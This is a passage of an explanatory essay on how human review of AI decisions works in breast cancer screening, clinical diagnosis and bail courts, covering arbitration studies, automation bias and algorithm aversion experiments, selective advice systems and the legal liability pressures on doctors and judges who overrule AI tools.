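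One reason may be that the arbitrators could compare the scan with the woman's earlier mammograms, which this AI does not analyse. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with about half of all the women in the AI teams' arbitrations. The arbitrators may have been reassured to see that nothing had changed. In GEMINI, a lack of change was the reason for 54% of the dismissals. Having relevant information that an algorithm doesn't use is usually a good reason to overrule it, but a slow-growing cancer can look much as it did three years earlier.

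The human teams' results show that arbitration is inconsistent. Real panels had recalled all 352 women whose cancers were found at the original screen. When new arbitrators considered the same human opinions about the same scans, they cleared 26 of these women. They also recalled some women whose cancers the original process had missed, so they were not simply worse. A programme that measures only how often its arbitrators overrule the AI will not detect this inconsistency. The arbitrators could also see which opinion came from the AI, which may change how people read scans.

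### Fewer readings, more disputes

Replacing a reader with an AI saves time on first readings, but some of that time goes to extra arbitration. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated the change for 115,973 women at five screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion to the NHS arbitration study. Ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

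The saving is much larger than the added work. If an arbitration reading takes five times as long as an ordinary one, total reading time falls by 32%. An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long to cancel out the saving. But some services let radiographers, who are trained to take and read mammograms, do the ordinary readings but not the arbitration. These services could save time overall and still run short of arbitrators.

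The number of arbitrations also depends on local rules. At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, introducing the AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142%. At the other centre, which already arbitrated every recall, the increase was 22%.

The threshold matters at least as much, and one that worked on old scans may not work on new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at 12 London sites in 2023 without affecting anyone's care, using thresholds based on scans from around 2016. In the first weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Raising the thresholds reduced the AI's figures to 6.7% and 10%. In a live programme, many of the AI's extra flags would have gone straight to the arbitrators.

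### Using the AI's own uncertainty

All of these programmes order a review only after a disagreement. An AI could instead refer a scan to radiologists when its prediction is uncertain, before anyone has read the scan. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which Sarah Verboom and her colleagues tried this on 41,469 old mammograms. Their AI estimates the probability of cancer for each scan and how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

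The uncertainty measure is needed because a probability of cancer can suggest more certainty than is warranted. The measure separated easier scans from harder ones. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on scans classed as certain and 0.87 on those classed as uncertain. The AI could decide 38% of the scans alone, and the simulated programme did about as well as two radiologists reading every scan. It recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9 and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.7.

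Uncertainty and disagreement send different cases to review. Review triggered by uncertainty spares radiologists from reading the easy scans, but it cannot catch the AI's confident errors. The Dutch strategy would have missed one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman, because the AI confidently judged her scan normal and nobody would have looked at it. At screening, one radiologist had cleared her and the other had not, and arbitration of that disagreement led to her recall.

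The radiologists may also struggle with the scans they receive. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists made more mistakes on the scans where the AI was uncertain. The AI's uncertainty is a reason to give a scan more attention, but a person may still misread it.

Newer systems also output an estimate of their own reliability. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that using one was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of the women it cleared did not have cancer. In ordinary screening, a system that cleared everyone would have a negative predictive value above 99%, so the test set must have contained a far higher proportion of women with cancer. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with the Dutch ones.

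### What the randomised trials tested

In MASAI, a Swedish study and the largest randomised trial in this field, an AI scored each mammogram, marked suspicious areas, and assigned the mammogram to one radiologist or, if the risk was high, to two. The trial did not test the settling of disagreements separately. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* gives the results for 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the AI and 1.76 per 1,000 under ordinary double reading, a difference that chance could easily explain. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

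This is the best evidence that AI-supported screening can be safe, because it measures the cancers that screening missed as well as those it found. It also shows that not every scan needs two readers. But it does not separate the benefit of sending high-risk scans to a second radiologist from the benefit of the marks on the images.

Another Swedish randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, comes closer to testing a way of resolving disagreements. It offered a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, rather than another reading of the same mammogram, to some of the women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whom an AI rated as high-risk. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among women who had the MRI. In GEMINI and the NHS study, arbitrators dismissed most of the AI's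 flags after another look at the mammograms, but an MRI can show a tumour that no reader could find on a mammogram.

More evidence will come from a trial of AI-assisted screening that England began in November 2026. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Would review work in a court or a welfare agency?

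The figures from breast screening will not transfer to bail decisions. A second look at a mammogram often takes less than a minute while the woman waits at home, but a second look at a bail decision may keep a defendant in a cell overnight. The base rates also differ greatly. Nearly all the women an AI flags are healthy, while about a quarter of the defendants in the New Mexico felony cases missed court. An arbitrator who usually overruled the tool would therefore be wrong much more often in a bail court than in a screening clinic.

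Child protection hotlines resemble screening more closely. A worker sorts many reports quickly, and an investigation, like a recall, gathers better information before anyone takes a drastic step. An agency could copy the PRAIM safety net by alerting workers only after they had decided to close a report with a very high risk score. It would learn less about its mistakes than a screening programme does, because much abuse never comes to light, whereas most dangerous cancers eventually cause symptoms.

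A court could use the same kind of alert when a judge was about to release someone with a very high score or jail someone with a very low one. The NHS researchers could count 93 wrongly overruled flags because cancer could still be found later in women the arbitrators had cleared. A court could not make the same count for the people its judges jailed, because it would not see what they would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

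The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that a review works better when it brings in new information. A second judge who reads the same short file is much like an arbitrator looking again at the same mammogram, but lacks the arbitrator's specialist training and has no biopsy to confirm the answer. A bail court could get new information by phoning the defendant's employer, which is its nearest equivalent to an MRI.

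## How does automation bias change what a disagreement means?

Automation bias can hide a disagreement, so that nobody reviews it. In breast screening, for example, a scan can go to a panel if the AI flags it and the radiologist clears it. But if she sees the flag first and talks herself into agreeing with it, the panel never sees the scan. Algorithm aversion can produce overrides that come from distrust of a machine rather than knowledge of the case. An organisation therefore can't learn much from the number of recorded disagreements unless it also knows what its staff thought before they saw the score.

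### Two kinds of error

A commission error is acting on a wrong output. A judge would make one if she detained the man at the bail hearing because of his 35% score, although his file showed that the missed court date belonged to someone else. An omission error is failing to notice something because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist skims an unmarked mammogram and misses a tumour. Omission errors are especially hard to review because the person making one never formed an opinion that could conflict with the AI's.

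Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such errors largely to how people divide their attention. People monitor an automated system less carefully when they are also doing other tasks. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and found other influences, including trust in the aid, confidence in one's own judgement, experience, workload and time pressure.

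Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, pooled four studies of clinicians who received wrong advice, three of them about reading heart traces. These clinicians made the wrong decision in 54% of cases, and a comparison group without the advice did so in 42%. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimates that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Most of the clinicians who erred after wrong advice would evidently have erred without it.

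Automation bias is clearer when a person starts with the right answer and switches to a wrong one. In four other studies that Goddard reviewed, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. But in the study with the 6% figure, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 12% of cases, so the aid helped on balance.

Making an aid more accurate can make automation bias worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) warns that clinicians become less able to detect the failures of a highly accurate system. Patients may still be better off. If an aid is wrong 20% of the time and doctors catch half of its errors, ten errors per 100 patients get through. If it is wrong 2% of the time and doctors catch none, two get through. But the doctors may also fail to notice if a faulty update makes the aid much worse.

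### The disagreement that never appears

In the X-ray example, the doctor is right 70% of the time, the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she reads each X-ray before seeing the algorithm's answer, the two disagree about 38 in every 100. Now suppose she sees the algorithm's answer first and, in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, adopts it without noticing.

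| Per 100 X-rays | Doctor reads first | Doctor sees the algorithm's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes on record | 38 | 19 |
| Apparent agreements | 62 | 81 |
| Apparent agreements that are wrong | 6 | 13 |
| Error rate among apparent agreements | 9.7% | 16% |

In six of the 13 wrong agreements, the doctor would have been wrong anyway. In the other seven, she would have read the X-ray correctly on her own, but the algorithm's error led her to the wrong answer. A review might have caught those seven errors, but nothing in the hospital's records would give it a reason to order one.

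Yielding to the algorithm can make decisions more accurate. If the doctor has the last word and nobody reviews disputes, yielding in half of them raises her accuracy from 70% to 75%, because the algorithm is right more often than she is. But yielding makes review less useful. If a reviewer settles the remaining disputes and is right in 75% of them, overall accuracy is about 82% instead of 84.5%, which halves the gain from review over always following the algorithm. A manager could also mistake the higher rate of agreement for evidence that both the doctor and the algorithm are reliable.

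These figures assume that the doctor yields at random. If the algorithm had been right in 16 of the 19 cases in which she yielded, her accuracy without any review would be 83%, better than the algorithm's. Her accuracy depends on whether she can tell when to yield, and the experiments suggest that people often can't.

### How far people drift towards a score

An experiment with COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, measured how much an algorithm's score shifts people's own judgements. Online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants and rated their risk. The researchers lowered the displayed COMPAS scores by three points for one group of workers and raised them by three for the other, within the limits of the scale. The first group's ratings averaged 3.9 and the second's averaged 6.0. The displayed scores differed by at most six points between the groups, so the 2.1-point difference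 in ratings was at least a third of the difference in scores.

Seeing the scores did not make the workers better at predicting. In a companion experiment with unaltered scores, workers predicted correctly for 51% of defendants with the scores and 54% without them, a difference that chance could explain. COMPAS alone was correct for 65%. A written warning about the tool's possible racial bias did not significantly change the workers' accuracy either. The workers had no legal training, so the size of the drift may differ for judges.

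Automation bias also affects trained radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

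| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled the radiologists, but right ones probably helped them too, so the drop combines both effects. Comparisons with unaided reading separate the two. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without the marks. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so experience may offer less protection than it seems to.

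*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports a similar effect for chest X-rays. The AI wrongly called eight healthy patients' X-rays abnormal. Radiologists made the same mistake on these images 51% of the time without AI, 86% when the AI's result would stay on file, and 80.5% when it would not. Some radiologists may have called an image abnormal to avoid a record of ignoring the AI's warning, which is a different problem from believing the warning.

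Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, they did so by an average of about 28 points per case.

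According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the measured effect. Much better models have since appeared, but the researchers planted the errors, so the result is better evidence about physicians than about the model. It does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because no group worked without it.

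All these experiments used far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* measured the effects of both correct and wrong advice. General practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw what they thought was an AI's opinion and could then change their answers. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses by 13 percentage points in everyday cases and by 16.5 in another set, while wrong advice lowered it by 24. If those effects held elsewhere, showing the advice would improve diagnosis overall unless the AI was wrong in more than about 35% to 40% of cases. This estimate is rough because the lesions differed between the groups, but it shows that an aid can be useful even when its users have a serious automation bias.

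Evidence from working clinics is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in a randomised trial had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who used the chatbot from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians ignored the chatbot or adopted its view mainly when it was close to their own.

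### When the second reader knows that an AI went first

Automation bias might be weaker if people knew which opinions came from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this with the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then reviewed the mammograms with the marks visible and made the final decision. For a random half of the cases, they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a colleague.

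The second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the AI or a colleague had read first, and in 13.6% when they did not. Both figures combine the two kinds of first reader, so they don't show that knowing about the AI made the second readers more careful. They do suggest that telling readers where an opinion came from can encourage checking, although hiding the source, as suggested earlier, may still be right where rank or loyalty is the greater danger.

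Sossavi and colleagues also found that, when first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, so this is not clear evidence against automation bias. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms for large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those for benign masses. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised so many false alarms.

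Across the whole study, the second readers corrected 213 of the 446 errors in the first readings and turned 68 correct readings into wrong ones. Thirteen of these 68 were cancers that the AI had marked and the second readers dismissed. They dismissed no cancers that a colleague had marked. Prejudice against the AI may explain some of the 13 dismissals, but in six of them the second reader didn't know that the mark came from an AI. Most of the tumours were small or subtle, and the AI's many false alarms may have made readers less patient with its marks.

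More than a third of the women in the sample had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Readers who expect to find cancer often may be more alert than those who see hundreds of normal scans in a row, so neither correction rate is likely to hold in a real programme.

### When people trust the algorithm too little

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in a series of forecasting experiments. In some of them, participants predicted how well business students would do and chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistakes.

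This makes automation bias harder to correct, because showing staff a tool's mistakes may teach them either to check its output or to ignore it. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Staff might therefore use a score more if they can make limited adjustments to it than if they can only accept or reject it.

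Experts underuse good advice as well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions in some cases and information about the patient's context in others. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

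When a radiologist disagrees with a more accurate AI, both mistakes make her too confident in her own answer. In the version of the earlier X-ray example with shared errors, the radiologist was right in 25% of disputes. If she wrongly assumed that the errors were independent, she would put her chance of being right at 37%, and higher still if she also discounted the AI's accuracy. When she and the AI agree, assuming independence makes their agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is.

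*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians gained little from a language model that scored much higher on its own. The randomised trial gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Physicians with access to the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group. Newer models are more capable, so physicians probably lose more accuracy now when they ignore correct advice.

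The Pakistani trial and this one are consistent with each other. A doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, so she can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. If she trusted the advice less overall, she would accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found much the same pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence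 of how people work with current language models. But they undermine the assumption that adding a person to an accurate algorithm must improve its decisions.

### When both agree and both are wrong

Some errors produce no disagreement even without automation bias. In the X-ray example, the doctor and the algorithm independently reach the same wrong answer in 6% of cases. Researchers call this false confirmation, because the algorithm appears to confirm the doctor's mistake. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues relate it to Kempt and Nagel's dispute with Jongsma and Sand over whether agreement needs checking too.

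Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. The AI did not necessarily cause those errors, because the physicians had already reached the wrong diagnosis before they saw its advice. It did harm only if they would otherwise have reconsidered, or if its agreement made them too sure to order another test.

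Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure that influence by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The closer the AI's estimate was to an expert's mistaken first estimate, the more closely the expert's second estimate matched the AI's. The experts also became more confident when the AI agreed with them. Some of the match may reflect the experts' consistency. An expert who said 30% both times would seem to be following an AI that said 31%, even if she had ignored it.

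Unexpectedly, experts working against a timer relied more on the AI overall, but their reliance depended less on how closely its answer matched their earlier estimate. They may have had no time to compare the two. Staff in a rushed department might therefore be less prone to false confirmation but more likely to simply copy the AI's answer.

An AI can also reassure people without making them re-examine the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their first assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, they often said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgement. A doctor's confidence after an AI has agreed with her is therefore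 a poor guide to whether the case needs review.

### Judging before seeing the score

The simplest remedy for hidden disagreements is to have people record their own judgement before they see the score, much as the radiologists in the German PRAIM study did. In the X-ray example, a hospital that compared the doctor's first answers with the algorithm's would find all 38 disagreements. It could send all of them to the reviewer, including those where the doctor later changed her mind, and get the full 84.5% accuracy.

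Recording a judgement does not stop people from abandoning it. The general practitioners assessing skin lesions all recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, their rate of correct diagnoses still fell by 24 points, and their confidence rose by 5.7. The first answer is useful as evidence of the change, but the hospital loses most of that benefit if it keeps only the final answer.

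First judgements may also become less independent over time. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had online workers estimate, for each of 50 defendants, the risk that the defendant would violate the terms of their release. Workers who never saw the algorithm's predictions gave a risk of zero 10.5% of the time, and these estimates were more accurate than their estimates overall. The algorithm never predicted zero. Workers who saw its prediction after making each of their own estimates learned to imitate it and almost stopped giving zeros, losing something they were good at. A judge who sees thousands of scores might do the same, so an organisation would need to test some first judgements made by people who had not been seeing scores.

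A first judgement is also of little use if the person doesn't take it seriously. A caseworker who knows that a score is coming may enter a quick guess and wait for the score. Withholding the score in a sample of cases would give her a reason to answer carefully.

### Warnings and prompts to think again

A warning can help if it draws attention to errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this with a simple task in which people classified images of dark and light cells. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had been told it was "20% wrong" made errors on 13% of images, compared with 20% for those told it was "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing about its accuracy. The two descriptions mean the same thing, so the wording mattered as well as the information. The "20% wrong" warning didn't appear to make people do worse when the AI was right. But the correct answers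 were easy to see, and a warning may help less when a doctor can't readily check the advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger prompt in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

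The lights prompted the physicians to reflect, but also gave them what were in effect further opinions, because the colours came from the average rating of three other language models. Other models are likely to detect an error that researchers have planted in one model's answer. They may be much worse at detecting a mistake that they would all make, and a green light would then add to false confirmation. To test whether prompting people to reflect is enough, a trial would have to compare these lights with a prompt that contained no information about the case.

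Other prompts have a mixed record. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success from teaching people about the bias or reminding them to verify the output. Some people look at the information that would expose an error without taking it in. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, finds that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation with nothing to check may only make a wrong answer more persuasive, so explanations are most useful when they point to something the reader can verify, such as a shadow on the scan or an entry in the file.

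Changing the display may be easier than improving users' habits. Goddard found some evidence that people rely on advice more appropriately when the advice is less prominent, when the system updates its stated confidence for each case, and when the system describes the situation instead of telling the user what to do. For the bail judge, the display might show the 35% and the facts behind it without the word "detain".

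### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen mainly propose showing the algorithm's prediction only when it will probably improve on the person's own. They were partly responding to data from an earlier experiment, in which people made a prediction and then saw the algorithm's. The person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of these, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's final answer worse.

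In Noti and Chen's system, a worker estimates the defendant's risk and an algorithm makes its own prediction from the file. A second model uses the file and both estimates to predict which is closer to the truth. The worker sees the algorithm's prediction only if the second model predicts that the algorithm is closer. Noti and Chen trained this second model on 6,250 earlier human predictions and tested it in an experiment with 1,096 workers. The system showed the algorithm's prediction in 37% of cases, and its choice of whether to show it was correct 74% of the time.

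| | No advice | Advice always shown after a first estimate | Advice shown selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between prediction and outcome (0 is perfect) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| How often workers adopted differing advice exactly | – | 31% | 74% |
| People who would have complied, marked high-risk | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| People who would have violated their terms, marked low-risk | 36% | 42% | 51% |

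The selective system gave the most accurate predictions of the three. On another measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, its lead over constant advice was smaller and the algorithm alone still did better. Workers also followed the advice more readily when they saw it less often. In another group, which received advice at random, workers who happened to get less of it gave it more weight. Rare advice may seem more important, or people may stop paying attention to advice that appears on every screen.

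But the last two rows of the table show a trade-off. At a 30% threshold, selective advice led to fewer needless high-risk labels than constant advice, but it missed more of the people who went on to violate their terms. This threshold implies that a missed violation is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless label. About 30% of the defendants in the data violated their terms, so per 100 defendants, selective advice avoids about 11 needless labels and adds about three missed violations, which are as bad as nearly seven needless labels. That slightly favours selective advice, but a court that considered missed violations much worse would prefer constant advice.

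Selective advice also requires a record of people's first judgements and of what happened afterwards. Noti and Chen had outcomes for every defendant because their data covered only people whom courts had released. A court could not train the same system to advise on the people its judges usually jail. If the system wrongly withholds advice from a judge, she won't know that its prediction differed from her judgement. The court should keep the predictions it doesn't show, so that someone else can find the disagreement.

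## What do law and liability push decision-makers to do?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's warning can dismiss it or order another scan. If she dismisses it and is right, the patient avoids a needless test and probably never hears about the warning. If she is wrong, the patient may die, and a lawyer can show a jury the warning she overruled. Ordering the scan protects her either way, so the legally safest choice for her may differ from the best one for the patient, who has to go through the extra test and wait for the result.

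### What jurors hold against a doctor

In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how much dismissing a warning counts against a doctor. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two malpractice suits and decided whether the radiologist was liable (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

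The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One group heard nothing about AI. Two were told that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and two were told that an AI had flagged it. In each pair, only one group learned the AI's error rate.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer participants sided with the patient if they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein warns that missing something an AI caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

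The error rate matters because jurors mostly see the overrides that turned out to be wrong. In the NHS arbitration study, arbitrators overruled the AI for 2,400 women, of whom 93 had cancer. If these had been live decisions, only those 93 women could have sued over a missed cancer. A jury would have heard that an arbitrator overruled a correct AI, and might never have learned that overruling the AI also spared 2,307 women without cancer a recall.

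Fear of a lawsuit could reverse such decisions. Suppose an arbitrator thinks a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall. Clearing all 2,400 women would miss 93 cancers and avoid 2,307 needless recalls. She should clear them all, because 93 missed cancers are as bad as only 1,860 needless recalls. But if the risk of being sued makes a missed cancer 30 times as bad for her, the 93 are as bad as 2,790 needless recalls, and recalling all the women is better for her. Bernstein calls this defensive medicine and expects it to raise costs and make patients anxious.

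Reading a short case differs from sitting through a trial, where expert witnesses testify and jurors argue with one another. But most malpractice claims settle, and the results could affect those settlements because lawyers have to guess what a jury would have done. Lawyers have little other evidence to guide them, because few courts have ruled on how AI changes a radiologist's liability.

Doctors may also worry about being sued for following AI advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give standard or nonstandard treatment. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow advice to give nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. This experiment was about choosing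 a treatment, not missing a tumour, but the two experiments together suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid liability should usually defer to the AI.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether a radiologist could disagree with an AI with less legal risk. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions of the missed brain bleed case. In one, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

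The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the radiologist's second reading reduced the blame without improving the result. The experiment can't show whether participants gave her credit for reading the scan twice or for forming her own view before she saw the AI's. If they gave her credit for forming her own view first, the law would reward a practice that is useful anyway, because an independent first reading reveals disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden. If any second look is enough, hospitals could gain legal protection by having radiologists just glance at the scan again.

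Even after two readings, more than half of the participants ruled against her. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says the consequences of disagreeing with an AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive to agree with it.

### Who should pay when the AI is wrong?

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, called for laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants responsibility to fall on the companies that make and sell the product, and on hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use it. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and publish data on how their products perform.

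The AMA's argument is strongest where a doctor cannot check the advice. For example, an AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor might be unable to tell what was missing. At present the developer may escape liability by arguing that the doctor was responsible. In an Alabama wrongful death case over a heart screening tool, the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

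But a shield of this kind would probably not help the radiologists in Bernstein's experiments who dismissed the AI's warning, because the warning was right. It would protect doctors who follow bad advice but not those who reject good advice, which would make deferring even safer. To remove the incentive to defer, lawmakers would also have to protect doctors who had good reasons to disagree with an AI and recorded them at the time.

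### How a recommendation becomes the default

The same pressure can exist without a lawsuit. A judge may expect an audit, a hostile news story or a lost election if she releases someone against a tool's advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker in this position. In the model, she weighs the same harms as everyone else but suffers an extra personal penalty if she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

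Let *a* again be the harm of a needless detention, *b* the harm of a wrongful release, and *d* the judge's extra cost if she releases someone against the tool's advice and he then misses court or is arrested. Without the extra cost, she should detain anyone whose risk is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). With it, she detains anyone above:

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

The court's 30% threshold fits harms of 3 for a needless detention and 7 for a wrongful release. If *d* is 5, the judge's threshold falls to 20%. Suppose she averages her own 15% estimate of the man's risk with the tool's 35% and gets 25%. By the court's standard she should release him, but she jails him to protect herself. For every 100 defendants like him, releasing them all would do 175 units of harm (25 × 7) and detaining them all would do 225 (75 × 3).

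A judge could also be penalised for jailing someone the tool recommended releasing. That penalty is likely to be small in bail cases, because nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have turned up to court, so the pressure on judges is mostly to detain.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that these penalties can make a recommendation worse than none. In their simplest example, the judge and the tool each see an independent number between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends detention when its number is above a half. With the same harms of 3 and 7, the example gives these results:

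| What the judge receives | Expected harm (no recommendation = 100) |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 100 |
| A recommendation, with no penalty for departing from it | 50 |
| A recommendation, with an unlimited penalty for wrongly releasing someone against it | 61 |
| A recommendation, with unlimited penalties for wrongly departing from it in either direction | 119 |

A one-sided penalty reduces the benefit by about a fifth. With unlimited penalties in both directions, the judge departs from the recommendation only when she is certain, so she doesn't use most of what she knows.

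McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the designer could have the tool issue fewer of the recommendations that people are afraid to overrule, or make no recommendation in the cases where it is least certain. Withholding a recommendation, like Noti and Chen's selective advice, gives the judge less information but leaves her free to use her own.

In the model, the judge makes the best possible use of what she knows, so extra pressure to follow the tool can only do harm. Real judges don't, and in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm, some pressure to follow it might have helped. Pressure does the most harm to decisions by people with good private information, such as the minority of judges who did better than the algorithm.

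### What happened in Kentucky

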